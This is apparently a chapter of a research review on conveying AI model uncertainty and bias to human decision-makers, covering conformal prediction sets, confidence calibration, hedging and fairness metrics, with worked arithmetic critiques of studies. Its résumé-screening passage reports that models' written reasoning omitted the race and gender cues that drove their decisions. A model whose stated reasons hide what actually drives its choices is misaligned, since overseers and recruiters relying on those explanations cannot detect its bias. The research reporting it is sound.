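The number of possible model scores no longer matters. In replays of data from earlier experiments, an algorithm that assumed alignment learned faster than one that didn't, except when predicting people's incomes from census data. People may not learn the way these algorithms do. The result also assumes that the learner finds out the truth after every decision, but a physician who orders no biopsy may never find out whether the patient had the disease.

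### Prediction sets

Instead of a probability, an interpreter can report a prediction set, a list of possible answers built to contain the true one at a stated rate. Split conformal prediction can build such sets from almost any model, even a badly calibrated one. Hullman and colleagues describe the steps, which an invented example with a target rate of 90% can illustrate:

1. The hospital collects 99 past patients whose diagnoses it knows and whose data played no part in training the model.
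2. For each patient, it calculates 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true diagnosis. A high result means that the truth surprised the model.
3. It sorts the 99 results and takes the 90th smallest as its limit. Suppose this is 0.85.
4. For a new patient, the set includes every diagnosis whose result would be 0.85 or less, which means every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.15.

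If the model gives a new patient 0.60 for cancer, 0.25 for an old scar, 0.10 for an infection and 0.05 for anything else, the set is {cancer, scar}. A patient with 0.95 for cancer gets the set {cancer}. The method works because the result of a new patient from the same population as the other 99 is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has at least a 90% chance of falling within the limit.

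That 90%, known as coverage, is an average over many patients and many possible calibration groups, not the probability that this patient's set contains the truth. For example, if the sets contain the truth for 95% of 900 straightforward patients and 45% of 100 unusual ones, coverage is exactly 90%. Hullman and colleagues note that applied papers sometimes call such sets "personalized" despite this. No method can guarantee coverage for each individual without assumptions about the data. Some versions guarantee it for chosen groups, but they need more data. Even the average guarantee can fail if the patient population changes over time.

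Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, tested whether conformal sets help people. They registered the experiment in advance and recruited 450 participants for three tasks: recognising objects in photographs shown for 0.22 seconds, identifying the emotion in online comments, and classifying names in sentences. In each task, 50 people worked unaided, 50 saw the model's top three answers, and 50 saw conformal sets with about the same coverage as the top three.

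People with conformal sets were more accurate than people with the top three in every task (p = 0.01, 0.02 and 0.0008). The effects were medium-sized (0.4 to 0.7 standard deviations). In the emotion task, accuracy was 59.1% with conformal sets and 55.4% with the top three. Conformal sets did not consistently make people faster. People followed the sets about as often as the stated coverage warranted. On the photographs, for instance, they chose an answer from the set, which had 94% coverage, 95% of the time, compared with 97% for the top three.

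The conformal sets were smaller on average, with 1.7 to 2.5 members, and their size also showed how uncertain the model was. The experiment can't separate these two advantages. It also had no group that saw a single answer with a calibrated probability, so it doesn't show that sets are better than probabilities. In two of the three tasks, the model's top answer was more accurate than the people using the sets. For emotions, that answer was right 67.2% of the time.

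### What to do with a set

A set doesn't show which of its members is most likely. Hullman and colleagues therefore object that its best use is underdefined, because they can't identify one correct procedure for someone who wants the best average result. Suppose the physician receives {cancer, scar} with 90% coverage. If she divides the probability equally, cancer gets 50%, exactly her threshold. If she knows that scars are four times as common as cancer and divides the 90% accordingly, cancer gets 18% and she holds off on a biopsy. The set omits the model's own 0.60, which would have favoured a biopsy.

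Kiyani and colleagues proposed a rule in 2025 for cautious decision-makers, which is to choose the action whose worst result within the set is least bad. Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, object that this ignores disasters outside the set. They derive a different rule for someone who wants to keep her expected loss low in the worst case. If α is the permitted error rate, each action has a worst-case loss of:

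worst loss inside the set + α × (worst loss outside − worst loss inside)

The second term applies only when the loss outside the set is larger than the loss inside it. Suppose a missed cancer has a loss of 100, an unnecessary biopsy has a loss of 1, correct decisions have no loss, and the set is {scar, infection} with α = 0.1. Under Kiyani and colleagues' rule, the patient goes home, because that has no loss if either listed diagnosis is right. Under Wang and Dobriban's rule, sending her home has a worst-case loss of 0 + 0.1 × 100 = 10, while a biopsy has a loss of 1, so she has the biopsy. In Wang and Dobriban's tests on medical diagnosis and other safety-critical tasks, their approach led to fewer critical mistakes than the alternatives.

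This answers the objection only for someone who wants protection against the worst case. The derivation also assumes that coverage holds for each patient, which split conformal prediction can't guarantee, although Wang and Dobriban report that the rule works well in practice without that guarantee. A physician who wants the best average result still needs to know how likely cancer is compared with a scar. The interpreter could print the model's probabilities beside the diagnoses, but the physician could rely on them only if they were calibrated, and the set's coverage doesn't show that they are.

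## Saying how uncertain a model is

A calibrated probability can't help a physician who doesn't see it. Language models usually answer in sentences that don't include one, so she has to judge from the wording how likely the answer is to be right. A model's internal confidence is the probability that its calculations give to the answer. Its stated confidence is what it writes, such as "70%" or "probably". Perceived confidence is how likely the reader thinks the answer is to be right. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) uses an invented multiple-choice question to show how these can differ. The model chooses a wrong answer, to which it gives a probability of 0.46, and writes an explanation that leaves the reader 95% sure the answer is right.

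### From internal to stated confidence

For a multiple-choice question, researchers can calculate a model's internal confidence from the probabilities it gives to possible next tokens. If the letters A to D get 0.10, 0.20, 0.45 and 0.05, the internal confidence in C is its share of their total, 0.45 ÷ 0.80, or about 0.56. For short written answers, Steyvers and colleagues asked the model whether its own answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true". Many companies don't let users see these probabilities. In longer answers, the probabilities also depend on wording, because a model that almost always names Paris as the capital of France may still split its probability between starting with "Paris" and starting with "The capital".

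Much of the information about a model's confidence is lost when the model puts it into words. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, tested 23 versions of openly available models on 1,000 multiple-choice questions in each of seven languages. Token probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by repeated sampling (asking the same question ten times and counting how often the most common answer appears), then hedges such as "probably", and last, stated percentages. The models favoured multiples of five, and some gave their chosen answer out of four less than 25%, although the most likely of four options must have a probability of at least 25%.

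Terranova and colleagues found that asking for a hedge made token probabilities less well calibrated. They measured calibration error by grouping answers with similar confidence, taking the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaging the gaps. The error of the token probabilities was 0.11 under a plain prompt and 0.28 when the model also had to hedge. For questions without answer options, hedges had a slightly lower error than token probabilities (0.49 against 0.54), but both errors are very large. Calibration was better in English than in most of the other languages.

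These were small and medium-sized models, and the loss may be smaller in larger ones. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* reports that token probabilities had better Brier scores than stated confidence for every model tested on 2,487 US medical exam questions, but for GPT-4o the scores were almost the same, at 0.09 and 0.10.

Exam questions may also be an easy case. *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* evaluated explanations of radiology for patients and found almost no correlation between the models' stated certainty and their accuracy (0.124 at most). The models presented 88.4% of their worst errors with high confidence. The share ranged from 61.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 100% for Grok. Readers can't correct for this by lowering every model's stated confidence, because some models are underconfident, as Claude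 Sonnet was in a trivia test in *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, where most of the chatbots were overconfident.

Better instructions improve a model's hedging. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, found that most leading models, including GPT-5, hedged poorly when simply asked a question. Telling GPT-5 mini to hedge when unsure reduced its calibration error on all three sets of factual questions, for example from 0.48 to 0.34 on the hardest. On the other two sets, its hedges were better calibrated than its stated percentages, but the percentages were clearly better at separating right answers from wrong ones. This favours percentages if someone can recalibrate them using a record of the model's past answers.

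### Putting another model's number into words

A language model may also have to describe a probability that another model calculated. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine language models 100 simulated predictions, each consisting of 100 sampled probabilities. The models had to choose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how certain the estimate was. The contexts ranged from cancer to restaurant recommendations.

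The models usually used the same phrase when given the same prompt again, but often contradicted themselves across predictions. For instance, a model might use "likely" for one probability and "unlikely" for a higher one. The models did much worse on certainty than on likelihood.

Part of the reason may be that the certainty task was hard. For a most likely value of 0.55, the standard deviation of the sampled probabilities ranged only from about 0.07 to 0.016, so anyone would find it difficult to distinguish neighbouring levels of certainty using 100 samples. But Cerda-Mardini and colleagues also gave the models the exact figures for likelihood and certainty, and the problem remained. The models may have confused an uncertain outcome with an uncertain estimate, since the outcome of a 0.55 risk is uncertain however precise the estimate is.

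A hospital can apply a fixed scale like this one with ordinary code instead of a language model. The code can translate 0.62 into "likely" every time and print the number beside it.

### What readers take from the words

Steyvers and colleagues showed people in the United States questions with a model's answer and explanation, and asked them to estimate the probability that each answer was right. Most participants had no expertise in the subjects. The three models were right on 50%, 55% and 63% of the questions, and with ordinary explanations people tended to overestimate the models' accuracy. Some of the error may be due to the choice of questions, because the researchers included many that were difficult for the models in order to get a wide spread of internal confidence. Someone who expected the models' usual performance would therefore have guessed too high. But people's estimates also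 separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the models' internal confidence did, which a general overestimate wouldn't explain.

In a second set of experiments, the team used explanations with three lengths and three levels of expressed confidence. Stronger wording made people more confident, as did the extra length discussed earlier. When the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. So the models' internal confidence contained useful information about their errors that their usual explanations left out.

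Readers of different languages can take different things from a hedge. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, recruited 45 bilingual people for each of three languages besides English. Participants saw a hard geography question and only the opening of a model's reply, such as "I think it's", and chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer. They relied on strongly worded openings 66% of the time in English and 79% in Japanese. Separately, the researchers found that 11% of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong in English and 15% in Japanese. They multiplied the two rates to estimate how often a reader would rely on a wrong answer when the wording was strong:

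English: 0.66 × 0.11 ≈ 7%

Japanese: 0.79 × 0.15 ≈ 12%

The multiplication assumes that people rely on right and wrong answers equally often, which is plausible here because they never saw the answers. GPT-4o hedged more in Japanese than in English, but readers gave those hedges less weight, so the extra hedging didn't protect them. Rathi and colleagues also cite earlier work in which people relied on plain answers even more than on emphatic ones. A model that doesn't mention its confidence may therefore seem very confident.

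Terranova and colleagues asked native speakers of several languages how sure a model was when it used a given phrase, and had them answer with a range instead of a single number. For the average English phrase, the range was 39% to 61%. Italian and Hindi speakers gave higher figures than others to the weakest phrases, while Japanese speakers gave lower figures to the strongest. A language model had written the phrases separately in each language, so the differences may come from the phrases as well as the readers. Either way, translating a report can change the probability that readers take from it, even if every word is a reasonable translation.

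### Less reliance or better judgment

A warning can make people rely on a model less without helping them decide better. Appropriate reliance means following the model when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong, so experimenters have to record agreement with right and wrong answers separately. If the questions are yes/no and the model is right half the time, a person's accuracy depends only on the difference between the two:

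accuracy = 50% + ½ × (agreement with right answers − agreement with wrong answers)

A warning that lowers both by ten points leaves accuracy where it was.

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, asked 404 people to answer eight medical questions each. Most participants saw answers from a fictional search engine, and everyone could use other sources. In two of the groups, a random half of the search engine's answers contained a hedge. First-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", made participants less likely to agree with the search engine and more accurate in their own answers. Impersonal hedges, such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems", had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

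By the formula, the first-person hedges must have widened the difference, even though they were placed at random and so gave no clue to which answers were wrong. They probably did so by leading people to check. This benefit may not carry over to a more accurate model. Suppose hedges lower agreement with wrong answers by 15 percentage points and with right answers by 5. If the model is right half the time, people's accuracy rises by 5 points. If it is right 90% of the time, their accuracy falls by 3 points, because there are nine times as many right answers as wrong ones. Hedges from an accurate model have to appear mainly on wrong answers to be useful.

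In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested whether more detail about where the doubt lies helps. They gave 192 people eight medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of them wrong. One group saw no information about uncertainty, and the others saw it for the whole answer, for each reasoning step or for each word. The last column of this table shows the difference that determines accuracy.

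| Uncertainty shown for | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.7% | 51.7% | 31.0 |
| The whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 21.5 |
| Each reasoning step | 82.0% | 51.9% | 30.1 |
| Each word | 88.6% | 57.3% | 31.3 |

Highlighting uncertain words raised overall agreement from 67% to 73%, but by about the same amount for right and wrong answers. None of the formats changed accuracy significantly, and the smaller difference for whole-answer uncertainty could be chance. Showing uncertainty for each step also made people check less. They clicked on a source for 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group that saw no uncertainty, and they searched the web less. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people found the diagram of steps clear enough to judge the answer from it. If so, their trust in the diagram was misplaced,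 because they were no more accurate.

The formats also differed in where the figures came from. The word scores were token probabilities, while the model generated the other scores as text. The researchers deliberately kept overconfident estimates because they are common in practice. The experiment therefore shows the effect of the figures available now, and better ones might have helped.

Showing people a model's confidence score can lead them to rely on the model more when it is more confident. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020), people who saw the score trusted the model more when the score was above 80%, while people who saw no score trusted it about equally throughout. But *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes earlier research in which showing confidence improved people's trust in this way but did not improve the decisions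 they made with the model. This can happen if people are no better than the model on the cases where its confidence is low, because using their own judgment then gains nothing.

The same paper reports better decisions after adjusting a calibrated model's output using prospect theory, which describes how people distort probabilities. But someone who reads the adjusted figure literally will get the wrong probability.

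### Explaining where the uncertainty comes from

*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) tested whether explaining a model's uncertainty adds anything to reporting it as a number. For eight claims, 208 people saw a model's verdict, its certainty as a percentage and two evidence documents they could open. One group also received an explanation of the certainty, which pointed out where the evidence agreed or conflicted. Another received an explanation of the verdict, and the third received neither. Participants could choose to use the verdict or do more research.

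The type of explanation made no significant difference to how often people used the verdict, but the certainty number did. People used 63% of the high-certainty verdicts and 47% of the low-certainty ones. By design, both kinds were right equally often, so the number could not help anyone tell right verdicts from wrong ones. Participants still used 73% of the right verdicts and only 36% of the wrong ones. The documents probably made this possible, and people named them as their most useful source, but the experiment had no group without them. The explanations also had a drawback, because people who received one were less likely to open every document (55% and 57% did, compared with 83% of those without one).

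The split between chance and missing knowledge (aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty) is another way to explain where doubt comes from. Holstein, Böcking and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing the Unknown*, ran two experiments with 80 people each. Participants estimated the price of a home, saw a price range from a simulated AI, and could revise their estimates. The researchers measured reliance by how far people moved towards the middle of the range:

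weight of advice = (revised estimate − first estimate) ÷ (AI's estimate − first estimate)

Someone who starts at $300,000, sees advice centred on $400,000 and revises to $350,000 has a weight of 0.5.

In the first experiment, wider ranges lowered reliance, but it made no significant difference whether the AI attributed them to chance or to missing knowledge. In the second, one group saw only the total uncertainty, and the other also saw a separate level for each kind. The average weights, 0.48 and 0.45, did not differ significantly. An exploratory analysis suggested that people who saw the separate levels rejected advice more often when one of them was high.

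These results don't show that people are unable to use the distinction, which matters when the decision-maker can wait for more information, as in the biopsy example. Holstein and colleagues' participants couldn't ask for another valuation, so it was reasonable for them to treat both kinds of uncertainty alike. A better test would let people pay for a second opinion and check whether they bought one when the uncertainty was epistemic.

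Professionals may respond differently from members of the public. In *Uncertainty-Awareness in AI-Augmented Decision-Making*, Jaki, Jussupow and Benlian (2025) gave 101 healthcare professionals and advanced medical students diagnostic recommendations with no information about uncertainty, a moderate amount or a high amount. Both amounts improved participants' understanding of the system and their mental load, and these two changes accounted for their more appropriate reliance on it. Jaki and colleagues recommend the moderate amount, but their evidence for preferring it to the high amount looks thin. The difference they emphasise is that the high amount didn't make the system seem more transparent, but perceived transparency didn't explain appropriate reliance.

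### "I don't know"

A model can also decline to answer, which differs from answering with very low confidence because the reader has no answer to check. Tao and colleagues count "I don't know" as zero confidence when they measure discrimination and leave it out when they measure calibration. This simplifies scoring, but a refusal actually means that the model's confidence fell below some threshold, which the reader usually doesn't know. She also can't tell from the refusal whether anyone knows the answer.

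The right threshold depends on the reader. Suppose a right answer saves a reader ten minutes of searching and a wrong one wastes forty. Relying on an answer then saves time on average only if its probability of being right is above 0.8. For a reader who loses only ten minutes from a wrong answer, the threshold is 0.5. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, replacing it with "I don't know" helps the first reader but deprives the second of an average saving of four minutes. Marking the answer "70%" would let both decide for themselves, as long as the figure was calibrated and they used it. When readers are likely to ignore the figure and a mistake would be serious, refusing to answer is safer.

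Testers can measure how often a model guesses instead of declining to answer. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis calculates a "hallucination rate" from AA-Omniscience, its test of factual knowledge. The rate is how often a model gives a wrong answer, instead of declining, on the questions it fails to answer correctly.

The hallucination rate counts wrong answers as a share of the questions a model got wrong or declined, so a rate of 50% doesn't mean that half of the model's answers are wrong. Suppose one model gets 80 of 100 questions right, gets 10 wrong and declines 10. Its hallucination rate is 10 ÷ 20, or 50%, but 11% of the answers it gives are wrong. Another model gets 40 right, gets 12 wrong and declines 48. Its rate is only 12 ÷ 60, or 20%, because it guesses less when it doesn't know, but 23% of the answers it gives are wrong. The rate also leaves out lucky guesses, which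 count as right answers, and a model could bring it down to zero by declining every question. Someone deciding whether to believe an answer needs to know what share of the answers given are wrong, and someone choosing a model also needs to know how many questions it declines.

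## Reporting a model's bias

A model's overall error rate can hide larger errors for some groups. In the biopsy example, a score of 0.62 was about right for patients in general but too high for women under forty. A physician warned only that "the model may be biased" wouldn't know which patients' scores were too high. People use "bias" for several faults, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

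### Three meanings of bias

A systematic error is a tendency to be wrong in the same direction. A model that overstates every patient's risk by ten points has one, and a hospital can correct it by subtracting ten points. Some systematic errors are harder to find because they begin in the measurements. *Artificial intelligence in anesthesiology education* describes work by Sjoding and colleagues on pulse oximeters, devices that estimate the oxygen in a patient's blood. Manufacturers had calibrated them mainly on people with lighter skin, and the devices overestimate oxygen in patients with darker skin. A model trained on these readings would inherit the error, and testing it against more of the same readings wouldn't reveal it.

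Bias can also mean a disparity between groups, as in the biopsy example. The oximeters produce one too, because their error depends on skin colour.

People also call a model biased when it relies on a feature that should not count, such as race in hiring. Whether a feature should count depends on the decision. Age can be a good reason to suspect a disease but is rarely a good reason to reject a job applicant. To test whether a model relies on a feature, researchers change only that feature and run the model again.

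A model can have one of these faults without the others. *The Perceived Roles of AI in Clinical Practice* describes a finding by Obermeyer and colleagues about a widely used medical algorithm that assigned risk by healthcare costs instead of severity of illness. Black patients were significantly sicker than white patients with the same risk score, so the algorithm was less likely to identify them as needing extra care. A model can cause this disparity without receiving anyone's race, and even if it predicts costs accurately. Conversely, a hiring model that favours white candidates for some jobs and Black candidates for others could select both groups at the same overall rate while relying on race in every decision.

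### Why one figure can't report a group disparity

Suppose a hospital tests a model that flags patients who may have a disease. The test uses two groups of 1,000 patients, and the disease is more common in group A.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 500 | 200 |
| Patients flagged | 500 | 200 |
| Flagged patients who have the disease | 400 | 160 |
| Share of sick patients flagged | 80% | 80% |
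| Share of flags that are right | 80% | 80% |
| Share of healthy patients wrongly flagged | 20% | 5% |
| Share of unflagged patients who are sick | 20% | 5% |

An interpreter could truthfully report that the model finds the same share of sick patients in both groups and that its flags are equally reliable. It would also be true that a healthy person in group A is four times as likely to get a false alarm as one in the other group. A reader given only one of these statements would get the wrong impression.

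The difference in false alarms follows from arithmetic. Let p be the share of a group that has the disease, s the share of sick patients the model flags, and v the share of flags that are right. For every correct flag there are (1 − v)/v wrong ones. Dividing the wrong flags by the number of healthy people gives:

false alarm rate = s × (1 − v)/v × p/(1 − p)

For group A, this is 0.8 × 0.25 × 1, or 20%. For group B, it is 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.25, or 5%. Alexandra Chouldechova used this relationship in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017). If s and v are the same in two groups but p differs, the false alarm rates must differ too, unless the model raises no false alarms or finds no sick patients.

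The hospital could equalise the false alarm rates only by giving up something else. To lower group A's rate to 5% while keeping 80% of its flags right, the model could flag only 125 people, and it would find 100 of the 500 who are sick. To raise group B's rate to 20% while still finding 80% of its sick patients, the model would have to flag 160 healthy people and 160 sick ones, so only half of its flags would be right.

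Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for risk scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. Suppose that sick patients have the same average score, a, in both groups, and that healthy patients have the same average score, b. If the scores are also calibrated within each group, a group's average score must equal its rate of disease:

p = p × a + (1 − p) × b

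For given values of a and b, only one value of p satisfies this equation, so two groups with different rates of disease can't both satisfy it. The exception is a perfect model, which gives every sick patient a score of 1 and every healthy patient a score of 0.

ProPublica reported that black defendants who did not reoffend were more likely than white ones to have received a high COMPAS score for risk of reoffending. The tool's developer replied that a high score was about equally reliable for both groups. Both statements can be true when the groups' recorded rates of reoffending differ.

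Different readers need different figures. A physician with a flagged patient needs to know how often flags are right for similar patients. A physician about to send an unflagged patient home needs the last row of the table, and a health authority worried about needless biopsies would look at false alarms. When it is unclear which decision the reader faces, an interpreter can report four counts for each group: sick and flagged, sick and missed, healthy and flagged, and healthy and unflagged. Anyone can calculate all the rates from these counts.

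The counts also show how much evidence there is. If a group contains only ten sick patients and the model flags eight, the rate is again 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 44% to 97%. A gap between the rates of two small groups may be due to chance.

### Whether explaining single outputs reveals bias

An explanation of one output can't contain any of these rates. At best, it can show that the model relied on a feature that should not count, and the reader still has to recognise the problem. This is difficult when the model uses a proxy, a feature that stands in for another one. For example, attendance at a women's college can be a proxy for gender.

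Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, had 350 people judge whether loan applicants would repay on time. They took real loan records and assigned each borrower a gender so that women repaid late more often. One model received the borrower's gender, and another received their university instead. In each set of ten applicants, the model predicted on-time repayment for three of the five men but only two of the five women. Some participants also saw a bar chart of how much each feature contributed to the prediction.

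Participants were more likely to notice that the model was unfair when the chart included gender, but a chart that included the university made no significant difference. With either chart, participants approved fewer women than those who saw no chart. Some seem to have adopted the model's reasons. One wrote that an applicant from a women's college "didn't go to a good college". The charts also made participants more accurate, partly because the researchers had built the link between gender and late repayment into the data, so people who followed the bias tended to be right more often.

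Doctors and nurses had similar trouble with images. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues (2023) in which 457 hospital clinicians diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure. Each clinician received help from both reasonably accurate models and deliberately biased ones, such as one that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. Half also saw heatmaps of the parts of the chest radiograph that influenced each prediction.

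Without help, the clinicians' accuracy was 73%. The ordinary models raised it by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and by 4.4 with them. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points without heatmaps and by 9.1 with them. The difference between those two losses could be due to chance, but its 95% confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the experiment doesn't rule out a moderate benefit from heatmaps.

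The heatmaps highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. But to detect the bias, a clinician had to recognise that the highlighted area was bone, connect it with age, and realise that age was driving the prediction of pneumonia. Telling clinicians "This model gives a high pneumonia score to everyone over 80" would have made those steps unnecessary, though the experiment didn't test this.

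Software may make better use of explanations. Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) audited hate-speech detection models in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*. They replaced words for one group with words for another, such as "black" with "white", and recorded how much the model's probability changed. They checked whether feature attributions on those words predicted the change. The methods that predicted it best either removed the word and reran the model, or used the size of a gradient and ignored its direction.

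One test used 4,000 predictions by Qwen3-4B, a small language model, and flagged the half with the highest attributions on the group words. Swapping those words changed the model's probability by an average of 5.02 percentage points in the flagged half and 0.09 in the other half. A much larger language model, asked to judge which predictions relied on bias, did worse. The average change was 4.42 points for the 399 predictions it flagged and 2.35 for those it passed. Attributions can therefore help an auditor choose which predictions to check, and the check only requires swapping the words and running the model again.

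The attributions were unreliable for choosing the fairest of several models. Running the swapping test on a sample of comments was better and often needed less computing. Neither method predicted gaps in group error rates better than chance. These gaps can even grow when a model relies less on group words. Wang and colleagues retrained BERT, an older language model, on extra copies of comments with the group words swapped. The average effect of swapping words about race fell from 3.17 points to 0.50, but the gap between comments about black and white people in how often the model missed hate speech grew from 10.0 points to 18.5.

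When people do notice a suspect feature, they trust the model less. Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025), in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, studied how 818 non-experts responded to charts explaining biased models' loan decisions. The charts came from five explanation tools, including LIME and SHAP. The better people understood a chart, the more bias they perceived and the less they trusted the model, which is a good result because the models were biased.

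Trust also depended on the chart's design. Making the model fairer raised trust by 0.44 standard deviations. Changing the design so that people perceived less bias raised it by 0.19, even though the model was just as biased. The study measured trust with a questionnaire. Goyal and colleagues' participants noticed the use of gender and still approved fewer women, so lower trust may not lead to better decisions.

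A language model's written reasoning may not mention the feature suspected of causing bias. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, had language models screen résumés that were identical except for signs of the candidate's race or gender, such as the name. Instructions not to discriminate worked well in simple tests, but when the researchers added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates.

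Keyword searches and a review by GPT-4o found no mention of race or gender in the models' written reasons. Karvonen and Marks then looked at 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the demographic details changed. They found no acknowledgment of those details in its reasoning on any of the 63. This resembles the planted-hint tests, with a name in place of the hint. A recruiter who read one of these justifications would have no reason to suspect bias, because it appears only when someone compares the model's decisions on the two versions of the résumé.

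Removing names doesn't solve the problem either. Some models favoured anonymous candidates who belonged to alumni groups of Howard or Morehouse, two historically Black institutions, over those from Georgetown or Emory. These colleges differ in more than their students' race, but a further experiment suggests that race was involved. The researchers used a separate set of examples with explicit demographic details to find directions in the models' activations that corresponded to race and gender. They then moved every activation to the midpoint along those directions. This reduced the gaps, including those linked to colleges, to below 2.5 points.

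The bias also depended on the prompt. When the prompt described Meta's culture and required a yes-or-no answer, three commercial models favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 points. When the models had to reason first, there was no measurable gap, but the gap returned when the prompt told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. A bias figure for a language model therefore means little unless it is reported with the prompt that produced it. The models tested date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

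### Telling people about the bias

If people can't detect a bias from explanations, the interpreter can describe it to them directly. Goyal and colleagues tried this halfway through their experiment. They told participants that the model accepted women at about 65% of the rate for men, and that decision-makers should keep this figure above 80%. They also told some participants which universities had mostly female students.

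Participants without charts did not make significantly fairer decisions after the warning. When they learned about both the bias and the universities, they were more likely to call the model unfair, but they may not have known which predictions to override. Participants with charts approved more women after the warning, which brought the approval rates for men and women closer together for the model that used universities. However, people who had both the charts and the warning were not significantly fairer than people who had neither, so the warning may only have undone the harm from the charts. Practice may also explain some of the change, because the warning always came before the second set of applicants. A few participants trusted the model regardless, including one who wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

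Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, report a more encouraging result. They asked 48 people, half Black and half white, to grant or deny parole to candidates based on real criminal records. The researchers had rearranged the data so that race and sex were unrelated to criminal history or reoffending. Participants made some decisions alone, some with an AI recommendation, and some with a recommendation and a chart of the AI's racial bias. The chart showed the size and direction of the overall bias and how much each feature contributed to it.

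Daish and colleagues measured the absolute gap between each participant's accuracy on Black candidates and on white candidates. The average gap was 26.6 percentage points without help, 16.7 with the AI, and 11.1 with the AI and the bias charts. They concluded that the charts made decisions fairer.

But participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with the AI and 32 with the charts, and absolute gaps shrink as the number of decisions grows. Suppose someone is completely unbiased and has a 60% chance of being right about any candidate, which is close to the average accuracy in all three conditions. With four candidates of each race, she might easily get three right in one group and two in the other, a gap of 25 points. If n is the number of candidates of each race, the average gap from chance alone is roughly:

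expected gap ≈ 0.8 × √(2 × 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ n)

The last column of this table gives the exact values, rounded to whole points.

| Condition | Decisions | Measured gap (points) | Gap expected from chance (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 8 | 26.6 | 27 |
| AI recommendation | 16 | 16.7 | 19 |
| AI and bias chart | 32 | 11.1 | 14 |

Unbiased participants would have produced almost the same pattern. The measured gaps with the AI are slightly smaller than expected by chance, possibly because the recommendations were designed to be right equally often for both races. A participant who followed every recommendation would have had a gap of zero.

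Daish and colleagues anticipated this objection. They report that a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats an experiment many times with random data, showed that the different numbers of decisions did not add significant variability. They give no figures, and the calculation above suggests the opposite. They sensibly used absolute gaps so that opposite biases in different participants would not cancel out. They could still use absolute gaps while comparing the same number of decisions from each condition.

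The share of parole denials that were correct also rose, from an average of 45% without help to 53% with the AI and 63% with the charts. The 45% is strange because half of the candidates had reoffended, so anyone who judges 60% of them correctly must be right in more than half of their denials. Perhaps some participants, with only eight candidates to judge, denied parole to very few, which would make this share unreliable.

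The charts also contained no real information about the AI. The researchers generated them at random and paired them evenly with right and wrong recommendations, so the charts could not help anyone tell which recommendations to reject. Any real effect would have had to come from making people think harder about race. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether an accurate report of bias would help.

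### Following biased advice

People who aren't told about a model's bias tend to reproduce it. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) gave 528 people four minutes to choose three of five candidates for a job interview. Two candidates were white men and two were Asian, Black or Hispanic men, and all four had similar qualifications. The fifth was clearly unqualified, so participants who paid attention had to choose two from one group and one from the other.

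People showed no significant preference when they received no advice or balanced advice, but their choices closely followed biased advice. The table gives the results for high-status jobs.

| AI recommendations that favoured white candidates | Participants who chose more white candidates |
|---|---|
| No recommendations | 49% |
| All | 90% |
| 74% | 75% |
| 26% | 25% |
| None | 9% |

People who rated the advice as poor still followed it to some extent. Their chance of choosing mostly white candidates fell by about 45 percentage points when all the recommendations favoured the other group.

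In the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), Wilson says that people accepted the AI's biases unless they were obvious. When the bias was total, participants did deviate from it slightly, but they had little opportunity to notice a pattern. Each person saw only one set of recommendations with total bias, and a single set that favours two qualified white men is weak evidence of bias. Participants also lost nothing by following the advice, because the other candidates were no better. The experiment shows that people didn't correct the bias on their own, but it doesn't show that they would have passed over a stronger candidate.

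The researchers also gave some participants an implicit association test before they chose candidates. The test measures how quickly people associate racial groups with high or low status, and employers use similar ones in bias training. Participants who took it tended to choose candidates who didn't fit the stereotype about 13% more often, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

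In a survey that Wilson cites, 80% of organisations with AI hiring tools said they don't reject applicants without human review. To tell whether the model favours one group, a reviewer who sees five candidates at a time would need its selection rates for each group across many vacancies and the qualifications of the people it considered.

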